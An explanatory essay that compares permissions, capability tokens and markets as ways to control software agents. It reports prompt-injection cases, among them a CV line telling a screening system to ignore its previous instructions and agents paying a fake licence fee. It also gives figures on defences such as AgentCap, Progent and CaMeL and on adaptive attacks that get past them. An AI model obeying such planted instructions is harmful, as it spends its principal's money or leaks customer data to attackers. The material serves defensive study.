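# Permissions and markets as ways to coordinate autonomous software agents

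## What permissions and prices each decide

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents that companies now deploy run on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how such an agent works. The agent takes in instructions, fetches any further material they call for, processes what it has found, may take an action, and returns a response.

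The language model only writes text, so it acts by making tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as "search the web" or "pay an invoice", and describes the inputs each one needs. When the model's output names one of these functions in the agreed format, ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues, often for many rounds. A conventional program can check each request and refuse it before the function runs.

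An agent that can pay invoices and hire other agents needs some form of control, which permissions and prices provide in different ways. A permission is a rule or grant that allows an agent to perform a stated action on a stated resource. A price attaches a cost or a reward to an action and leaves the choice to the agent. The two mostly settle different questions, although they compete in some places and people sometimes present them as rivals.

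For example, a company wants an English translation of a market report that exists only in Korean. The company (the principal) gives the job to its purchasing agent, which may hire other software agents and spend up to $200. The purchasing agent can also reach the company's email and shared files because it needs them for other work.

### Prompt injection

While it looks for a translator, the purchasing agent reads web pages that strangers wrote. Some may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

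Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats the contents of a form as a command. A language model can't separate them this way, because it receives the principal's instructions and the stranger's web page as one run of text and predicts the next piece from all of it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and using conventional software to limit what the agent can do when they do.

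Attackers have started to use the technique on the open web. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched public pages for known injection patterns. Malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). The same article reports that the security firm Forcepoint found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Many of the injections were pranks, and neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* tested 26 language models in an agent with no spending limit, and four of them paid a fake $3 licence fee that a real website demanded. The purchasing agent's $200 limit would not have stopped that payment.

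### Three questions about one purchase

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a translation agent that charges $120. The company has to settle whether its agent may hire it, whether the translation is worth $120, and who bears the loss if the job goes wrong.

Permissions decide whether an agent may take an action, and the answer is yes or no. Security engineers call this decision authorisation. One definition in NIST's *authorization* glossary entry is the process of verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. Authentication, which NIST defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, is a different check. A translation company's server can confirm that a request comes from the purchasing agent without confirming that the agent's principal allows it to spend $120 or send the report to an outsider. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions after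 a prompt injection still passes authentication, because it is the same agent with the same credentials.

Whether the purchase is worth making is where prices come in. The agent can compare $120 with a rival's $45, or with the cost of an employee's afternoon. The permission is no help with this. Under the company's limit, a $190 translation is exactly as acceptable as a $45 one. (The limit is itself a permission, even though its unit is dollars. It bounds what the agent may spend and contains no information about what a translation is worth.)

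Prices are an equally poor substitute for permissions. Suppose another translation agent offers to translate the report for $20 if it can read the company's customer files to learn the right terminology. That is the lowest price, so an agent that compares only prices will accept it. The company could in principle put a price on exposing the files and have its agent weigh that against the saving, but someone would have to estimate that price, and the customers, who have the most to lose, take no part in the deal. Economists call a cost like theirs, which falls on someone outside the transaction, an externality. A permission that excludes the customer files requires no such estimate.

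Who pays for a mistake depends on the contract and the law. Suppose the translation turns a sales figure of 40,000 units into 400,000, and the company orders stock to match. The company had allowed the purchase and the price was fair, but neither fact settles who bears the loss. Permissions and prices can still help, since a record of permissions shows who allowed what, and a seller can charge more in return for a guarantee. But the records have to be good enough. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe how people commonly give agents their own passwords. This leaves a gap in accountability, because the service on the other end may be unable to distinguish the agent from the person. They say the gap is particularly damaging in financial transactions, where nobody should be able to deny afterwards what they authorised.

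### Who gets the work

Now suppose that three translation agents all meet the company's conditions. The purchasing agent may hire any of them. Which should it hire?

Permissions limit which agents may do a job, but they don't allocate it to one of them. So a company that asks whether to use permissions or a market has partly misdescribed its choice. For allocating work, the usual alternative to a market is central assignment, in which one controller decides who does what. Among language-model agents, the controller is often another program, which developers call an orchestrator or a router. It uses whatever information it has about the available agents to send the task to one of them. In a market, the agents would instead bid for the job, and the buyer would choose based on price and whatever it could learn about quality.

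This choice is older than software. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, noted that a department store can assign space to its sections by management decision or let them bid for it. Either way, the store still has to decide who may enter the stockroom.

Putting access and allocation together gives three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who picks the translator | What keeps the customer files in |
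| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions with central assignment | The company's orchestrator, from agents it knows | A check that refuses the request |
| Permissions with a market | The purchasing agent, from competing bids | The same check |
| A market with few permissions | The purchasing agent, from any bids it can find | The expected cost of a leak, such as a lost deposit or a claim for damages |

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends roughly the middle row. It calls for designing agent markets deliberately and putting guardrails in place beforehand, since agents can make thousands of decisions before a human could look at one. In one of its scenarios, a robot pays a second robot to do a task near the second robot's location. The second robot pays an online agent, which knows more about where the other robots are, to help judge whether the offer is fair.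 Tomašev and colleagues expect the default to be closer to the bottom row, with a market that grows up without a designer and has few barriers between it and the human economy.

Even a market with few permissions needs some, because there would be nothing to trade if any agent could empty another's account or alter a rival's bid. *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler's 1988 proposal for software markets, already included controlled access in its foundations. A fourth combination, central assignment with few permissions, is fairly common in practice. NIST describes agents that run under an employee's own account and can reach whatever the employee can. Convenience seems to explain this arrangement better than any argument for it.

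### Hayek on knowledge, Coase on firms

The classic argument for leaving allocation to prices comes from Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people and is lost in the statistics that a central planner would have to use. Prices let people respond to it without having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users of tin economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Similarly, a translation agent with idle computing time and a glossary from a similar job can quote $45 without the buyer needing to know why. Hayek did not think prices were best in every case. He judged a system by how fully it uses existing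 knowledge, and he granted that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. For software agents, the choice therefore depends largely on how much an agent's bid can reveal that an orchestrator could not easily discover by testing the agent or reading its logs.

Coase had begun from the opposite puzzle, which was why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. Inside a firm, a worker moves between departments because a manager orders it, not because of relative prices. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because the parties have to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs, and include the cost of checking and enforcing the deal. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to obey the employer "within certain limits" and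 the employer fills in the details once it is clear what needs doing. This is very nearly permissions with central assignment, where the limits correspond to the permissions and the manager's orders to the orchestrator's choices. One giant firm does not take over the whole economy because organising has costs too. These tend to rise as a firm grows, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. People also base predictions about software agents on this comparison.

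Neither argument covers a buyer whose goals an attacker has replaced. The users of tin in Hayek's example want tin, but a purchasing agent compromised by prompt injection spends the company's money on what the attacker wants, so its bids no longer reflect what the company values.

### What would count as evidence

Since permissions and prices settle different questions, no single contest between them could produce a winner. Each arrangement needs its own tests.

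The obvious way to measure how well permissions work is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Researchers can plant instructions in what an agent reads and compare the rate with the controls on and off. A useful test also reports how many legitimate tasks the agent still finishes, because an agent with no permissions at all would have an attack success rate of zero. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs, so whoever writes the permissions has to know what the task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can apply this principle when an agent's actions are hard to predict at deployment. Evidence about what access companies actually grant would therefore matter as much as evidence about whether the checks work.

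A fair comparison of a market with central assignment uses the same agents and tasks for both and counts the cost of producing and reading bids against the market. It also uses a competent orchestrator, such as one with a record of how each agent did on earlier jobs, because beating random assignment would be weak evidence for the market. If Hayek's argument carries over to software, bidding should help most where agents have information that the orchestrator lacks, and only if the bids are informative. That makes calibration important, meaning how closely an agent's stated chance of success matches how often it succeeds. A translation agent that bids with full confidence on every job will win work it should have left to others. The evidence would favor central assignment if an orchestrator got equally good translations for less money overall, or if bidding cost more than the market's better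 choices saved.

Supporters of a market with few permissions have the most to prove. They would have to show that charges, deposits or liability limit harmful actions when some participants are hostile and some agents are following planted instructions. Trials among well-behaved agents cannot show this. A fair trial would let attackers open many accounts under different names (Sybil identities), so that losing one deposit or one reputation would matter little to them. It would also count harm to people outside the transaction, such as the customers in the company's files, and separate losses that money can repair from those it cannot. A refund can make up for a bad $120 translation, but it cannot retrieve customer files that the purchasing agent has already sent out.

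## How permissions are issued, checked and passed between agents

A permission can keep the customer files inside the company only if someone stores it as data and a program checks it before a tool runs. Operating systems have long done this in two ways, and the difference between them matters for agents that read text from strangers and start helper agents.

### Access lists and capabilities

Permissions can be laid out in a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, where each cell lists the actions that the program may perform on the resource. An access list is one column of this table, stored with the resource. Customer files, for example, would be stored with a list of the programs that may read them. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program holds its own permissions as unforgeable tokens called capabilities.

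Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access lists and capabilities differ in how programs use their permissions. Many people had treated the two as equivalent because both can record the same table of permissions. With an access list, a program asks for a file by name and the system checks whether the program's user may open it. The program doesn't choose which permission to use, which the paper calls ambient authority. A capability both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it, so the program has to choose which permission to use.

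Access lists are also coarse in practice. It is hard to keep a list of programs current when they start and stop constantly, so most systems list user accounts instead, and every program a user runs gets all of that user's access. A purchasing agent that starts a dozen short-lived helpers would need an account for each one or have to share its own with them.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. To look them up, `cp` needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` could do its job with access to nothing else, although Unix gives it the user's full access anyway.

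The object-capability model is a strict version of the second approach. Programs can affect each other only by sending messages along references they hold, and a program can obtain a reference in four ways:

- Initial conditions: the company sets up the purchasing agent with a reference to its payment tool.
- Parenthood: the agent creates a helper, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
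- Endowment: the agent gives the helper some of its own references while creating it.
- Introduction: the agent, which holds references to both the helper and a glossary, sends the helper a message containing the glossary reference.

Nobody can guess or forge a reference. If no program passes the helper a reference to the customer files, it can't open them, whatever it reads on a web page.

Miller and colleagues argue that an owner can keep the ability to revoke access by handing out a reference to a forwarding program instead of the resource itself. When the owner stops the forwarder, access ends for the recipient and everyone the recipient shared it with. They were replying to the common objection that nobody can take a capability back.

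The helper might still learn what the customer files contain, and this is harder to prevent. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program can access directly, from authority, which includes what it can cause through other programs. If the purchasing agent can read the files and send messages to the helper, it can copy the contents into a message, even if a rule bars the helper from opening the files itself.

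### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a "nearly true" incident from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

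The compiler had the right to change the billing file, although the user did not. It was a deputy for both the user and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two sources of authority, but some programs needed more. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

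Capabilities remove the ambiguity. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler.

The purchasing agent is also a deputy, with access to the company's email and shared files, but Hardy's solution only partly protects it. The compiler was ordinary code, and it would always have used the user's capability for the user's output. A language model chooses which capability to use based on everything it has read, including an attacker's text. If it holds capabilities for both customer files and email, a prompt injection may get it to use both. Capabilities limit the damage to what the agent can do with those it holds at the time, which is a reason to issue very few of them and make them expire quickly.

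### One payment through AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built such a system in *AGENTCAP*. AgentCap sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting the two. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay $120 to the translation agent it has chosen, and the company uses the paper's sample banking policy.

The agent proposes a call to the tool `send_money`, with a recipient and an amount, and declares an intent such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine, which is ordinary software with no language model, then checks seven conditions. The tool must be in the policy's catalogue, and the policy must allow the declared intent for that tool. The agent must have a high enough trust score, and AgentCap must not have sandboxed it for earlier misbehaviour. The agent must already hold a valid token for any prerequisite, which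 for `send_money` is checking the balance. The new permission must not complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session, such as reading sensitive data and sending messages to outsiders. Any protected arguments must come from an acceptable source.

The intent check ties a permission to one approved purpose, so the agent can't reuse it for another. The check is weaker than it sounds because the model supplies the intent, so a hijacked agent can declare `pay_bill` as easily as an uncompromised one.

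AgentCap also checks where a call's arguments come from. The policy's author marks some arguments as protected, such as the recipient of a payment, and divides the agent's sources into trusted and untrusted. The principal's instructions and selected fields in the company's own applications are trusted. Web pages and incoming documents usually are not. AgentCap refuses the call if the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted material. This stops an agent from paying an account whose number an attacker planted in an invoice.

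AgentCap would also stop the agent from paying an honest translator it had just found on the web. An agent that hires strangers gets their payment details from them, so AgentCap would block the payment until the account appeared somewhere the company trusts, such as a register of suppliers. This would seriously restrict an open market, which would need some way for newcomers to get onto such a register.

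If all seven conditions hold, the policy engine signs a token that contains the agent, session, action, resource, intent, expiry time and number of calls allowed. Under the sample policy, the agent gets one call and has 30 seconds to make it. The agent presents the token to a separate gateway, which verifies the signature and confirms that the token matches the requested action and resource. The gateway also checks that the right agent is presenting the token, and that the token has calls left and has not expired or been revoked. The payment tool runs only if all these checks pass. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80, far less than a language model needs to respond.

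Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. The score starts at 0.8, and each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7. A normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After three anomalies the score is 0.27, and AgentCap revokes all of the agent's permissions. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal, which lowers the score to 0.56, stops further payments. By the paper's formula, the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8, even if the refusal came from a mistake in the policy.

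### Passing a permission on

An agent that splits up a job has to give its helpers some access. Attenuation means passing on a permission in a form that can be narrower than the original but never wider. In AgentCap, a token has an action *a*, a resource *r*, a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e*, and a depth *d*, which is how many more times agents may pass it on. If *a′*, *r′*, *b′*, *e′* and *d′* are the same items in the new token, the rule is

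*a′ = a*, *r′ = r*, *b′ ≤ b*, *e′ ≤ e*, *d′ < d*.

For example, a supervisor agent holds a token for 10 calls that lasts 60 seconds and has depth 2. It gives a worker a token for 3 calls, 30 seconds and depth 1, which satisfies the rule. If the worker then requests a token for 5 calls based on the one it holds, AgentCap refuses because the worker's token allows only 3, even though the supervisor's allows 10. The worker could pass 2 calls to a helper at depth 0, but the helper could not delegate further.

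An agent signs each token it passes on. When the helper makes a call, the gateway follows the chain of signatures back to the policy engine and checks for revocation at every step, so revoking the supervisor's token also disables the worker's and helper's tokens. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated access or reuse it in an unrelated session.

The rule compares each new token only with its parent, so a supervisor with 10 calls could give 10 calls to each of five workers without breaking any of the inequalities. Preventing this requires a counter shared by all the workers, which the rule doesn't include. The rule also requires the resource to stay the same, so a supervisor with access to a whole folder can't use the rule to pass on access to a single file.

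The budget limits the number of calls, not the amount of money, so one call could transfer $120 or $120,000. The sample policy protects the recipient but doesn't cap the amount, and the policy language has no field for a cap. The company's $200 limit would have to come from somewhere else, such as the payment tool or a signed spending mandate.

Macaroons, a kind of token from 2014, are more flexible. Their main property is that any holder can add a condition that narrows the token, but no holder can widen it (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026, *Delegation Without Trust*). Macaroons use a chain of keyed hashes. A server computes the first signature from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a condition, such as "only the glossary file", the holder hashes it using the current signature as the key, then passes on the new signature in place of the old one. The recipient can add more conditions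 in the same way but can't recover the old signature, so it can't remove existing conditions. The server can check the token by recomputing the whole chain from the original key. The holder can narrow a token without contacting the server, which is convenient when agents hire other agents. However, anyone who steals a plain macaroon can use it. AgentCap avoids this by tying each token to one agent and session.

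### What agent frameworks provide by default

Most web services use a different standard, OAuth, which handles the familiar request to let an app see your calendar. The user approves, and an authorisation server gives the app a token with limited scope and lifetime, so the app never gets the user's password. An extension called Token Exchange lets a service trade one token for another that records whom the service is acting for.

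MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. The server checks the token outside the language model, and each token works only for the server it names, so a dishonest server can't use it elsewhere. Dantuluri and Sundi find that when one agent passes work to another, MCP neither requires access to narrow at each step nor records the chain of agents back to a person. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that MCP also has no standard way to check the source of an argument or forbid a dangerous combination of tools.

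In a paper from August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi compared MCP with three popular frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They examined whether an agent could exceed the access it was given if an attacker fully controlled its output. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. None of the three frameworks confined a hijacked agent by default. MCP gave partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other three threats they considered, which were confused deputies, escalation of privileges and compromised helpers. Developers can add their own checks, so an agent built with one of these frameworks isn't necessarily exposed. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

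The authors also built a broker, a program that narrows tokens and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised helper could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. These numbers mostly reflect the set-up, because the authors chose the size of the environment and the baseline gives every helper a credential that works everywhere. They haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product that applies the same principles. The paper also rates MCP both as a framework and as a standard, and the two ratings differ on key rotation, revocation and audit records. The finding that frameworks leave authorisation to developers seems more reliable, because a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which the paper cites, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other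 toolkits.

Deployed systems often fall short even of what MCP offers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers. More than 40% exposed tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers the team tested had at least one flaw in how they authenticated users.

### How many attacks a check stops

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with attacks planted in the material the tools return. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AgentCap on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases, and on 1,054 attacked cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent. Clean utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

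| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Clean utility lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

These reductions are large, and the loss of performance on ordinary tasks is moderate. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed three fewer ordinary tasks out of 97, and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. The InjecAgent losses come from only 51 clean cases, so 5.9 points is three cases. Each condition had only one run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary across repeated runs.

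Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some aimed to change only what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't detect. In others, the attacker chose an argument that the policy hadn't protected. In the rest, the attacker's value arrived through a field that the policy's author had forgotten to label. The last two kinds result from errors in the policy, which are easy to make. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a program to analyse policies, and it found that two conflicting rules in their customer-service policy made it impossible to delete a customer.

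On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentCap had a lower attack success rate than Progent, an earlier system, with both models. With GPT-4o, it completed 78.35% of the clean tasks, against Progent's 68.04%, and 74.88% of tasks under attack, against 59.64%. The researchers wrote AgentCap's policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, and froze them before the test, while a language model wrote Progent's policies during each task. Some of AgentCap's advantage may therefore come from having a person write the rules, and a company would have to pay for that work with every new set of tools.

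### Rules written during the task, and plans fixed before it

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) updates an agent's permissions as it works, which is useful because nobody knows at the start exactly what access a job will need. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs only to find that email, but the list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs two or three more tools. At each step, a language model proposes new rules, such as "send Slack messages, but only to Alice". Conventional software then checks whether the proposal allows anything that the old rules didn't. A narrower set of rules takes effect automatically, and a wider one needs approval. If an injected instruction leads the model to propose access to outgoing email, the software flags the change as an expansion.

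With GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On a third benchmark, ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues had set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so there was little to review, though people don't always read approval prompts carefully. Many of the failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person without inside knowledge would also struggle to tell them apart.

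MiniScope, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe as using task-specific permissions, belongs to the same family. CaMeL instead settles the plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short Python program that contains every tool call. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, but can't change the program. For the translation job, the program might search for translators, extract each one's price, choose the cheapest and pay. A dishonest web page could still give a false price, but it couldn't make the agent email the customer files to someone, because the program contains no such step.

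CaMeL also tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before a tool runs. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, a looser use of the word than Hardy's. FIDES uses similar tags, which record how trustworthy and how confidential each piece of data is and stay with the data as the agent works. Such designs, known as information-flow control, address the problem Miller and Shapiro identified, where one program passes along data that another may not read. An agent with permission to read customer files and send email would still be unable to put the files' contents in an email.

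Defenses against prompt injection such as CaMeL and FIDES make agents less flexible and require more computing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports from the CaMeL paper that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, although its developers showed that some information could still leak indirectly. The amount of extra text varies widely with the implementation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that a version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's text, while one based on FIDES added 29.6 times. The FIDES version sent the full history to the planning model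 at every step, whereas the CaMeL version called that model once.

### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all of these figures come from attack texts written before the defence existed, but real attackers can try again when an attack fails. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in the originally published results. Those defences tried to make the model recognise or resist malicious text. A check outside the model ought to be harder to beat, since an attacker who persuades the model still has to get a forbidden action past ordinary software.

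The evidence mostly supports this. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that revises its text according to which attempts succeed. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model and no defence, the attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Progent let through 7.7%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also lost the most utility on tasks without attacks on four of the five models. The team includes the designers of ROPE, which also did well, so ROPE's results deserve a little more caution than those of the other defences.

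Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. With no defence and fixed attacks, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's action in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as the amount or recipient, and 87.5% when the user had told it to follow whatever instructions it found. With Progent or ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% in all three groups. Progent's rate was low partly because it gave the agent only read-only tools on many of the most open tasks. That is safe, but it would stop a purchasing agent from buying anything, and a principal who uses a market wants to leave the choice of seller and price open.

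Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced average attack success over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the researchers say this attack may simply have been weak. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, makes security tools of this type.

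Other results are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command shell, and tested them with five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither clearly reduced attack success, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where the researchers measured it. The researchers made these adaptations themselves, and other versions might do better. Still, the result is plausible because a command shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools an agent may call still permits a great deal. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) also reports an attack that succeeded against CaMeL, despite its fixed plan.

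AgentCap's zeros come from the benchmarks' fixed attacks, so it has not yet been tested this way. A tougher test would also measure the check separately from the model's own resistance to attacks. *AgentDojo* scores combine the two, since an attack can fail because the model ignored it or because the software refused the call. *Bounded Agents* (2026) isolates the check by assuming that the model is fully compromised and inserting the attacker's tool call directly.

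### What a check cannot judge

A check that never fails still enforces only the policy it is given. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced the attack success rate to zero, from 46.5% with one model and 44.1% with another. But attackers still diverted payments to known payees, which the benchmark didn't count as successful attacks. In another case, an agent followed an attacker's instructions and emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request, which the written policy didn't forbid.

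Better policies would prevent some of this, but rules are hard to write for tasks that require acting on what a stranger wrote. Narisetty and colleagues use the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. If the policy allows calendar entries based on emails, an attacker can send a false invitation. If it doesn't, the agent can't do its job. The usual solution is to ask the user, who may well approve the false invitation. An agent that hires a translator based on the translator's own web page faces the same difficulty, with money at stake.

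A permission check also doesn't assess whether a purchase is worthwhile, since any price within the company's $200 limit passes. The software will approve paying for the same report twice unless a rule forbids it. Nor will the check catch a wrong sales figure in a translation, because the error doesn't involve a forbidden tool call.

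## Who grants permission, and how well they do it

Users, employers and platforms each decide part of what an agent may do. When an employee sends the purchasing agent to an online shop, the employee approves the agent's requests, the employer writes the rules it works under, and the shop decides whether to let it in. Any of them can stop the purchase. Users tend to approve too much, employers can't foresee every case, and platforms may have commercial reasons to refuse access.

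### Users and approval fatigue

People were answering permission requests on their phones long before software agents began making them. In 2012, an Android phone listed the permissions an app requested before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each study, only 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant.

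Coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer, ask for permission far more often than a phone does. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic Added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

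A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve those too. Whether people notice a dangerous command among the routine ones is better evidence, and Anthropic tested this. Its testers blocked a disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), according to the developer site Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking less often would therefore help, but even early in a session people missed about five out of six.

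This matters for defences that rely on a person as the last check. The success rate of attacks against Progent fell to zero when someone reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of an agent's permissions. An employee who has already approved 50 requests that day is probably not looking for attacks, as that reviewer presumably was.

People seem to pay more attention to plans. Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts work, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of them. Many of those plans were probably not what the user wanted, so the figure is a poor measure of how well people spot danger, but it suggests that they read the plans. For the translation job, the employee could approve one plan to compare three named translators, send them only the report and spend at most $150. Software would then have to keep the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does, because the agent could otherwise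 do something the employee hadn't approved.

A sandbox can also reduce prompts. It isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer so that the agent can run commands inside without asking. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its own use. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and it works less well for jobs that need the network. A sandbox could keep the purchasing agent away from the customer files but couldn't stop it from wasting $200, because the agent can't do its job without reaching strangers' websites and paying them.

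Claude Code's auto mode leaves the decision to a classifier, an AI model that judges whether each command is dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, while enterprise customers still have to turn it on. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of real sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one using the 1,053 commands, because auto mode was optional before it became the default, and the developers who chose it may have been doing different work.

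Anthropic makes the agent and the classifier and designed the test. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions: among its team and enterprise customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large, and if it is even roughly right, asking a person to approve each command is a poor safeguard. The classifier also missed about one dangerous command in nine. Neither the classifier nor a permission check can assess whether a purchase is worth making, so someone has to decide that before the agent starts.

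### Employers and rules written in advance

Coase noted that an employment contract can leave the details for later. An employee who meets an unusual case can ask a manager or work out the rule's purpose. A company that writes a policy for an agent has to supply the answer beforehand, or at least recognise which cases should go to a person.

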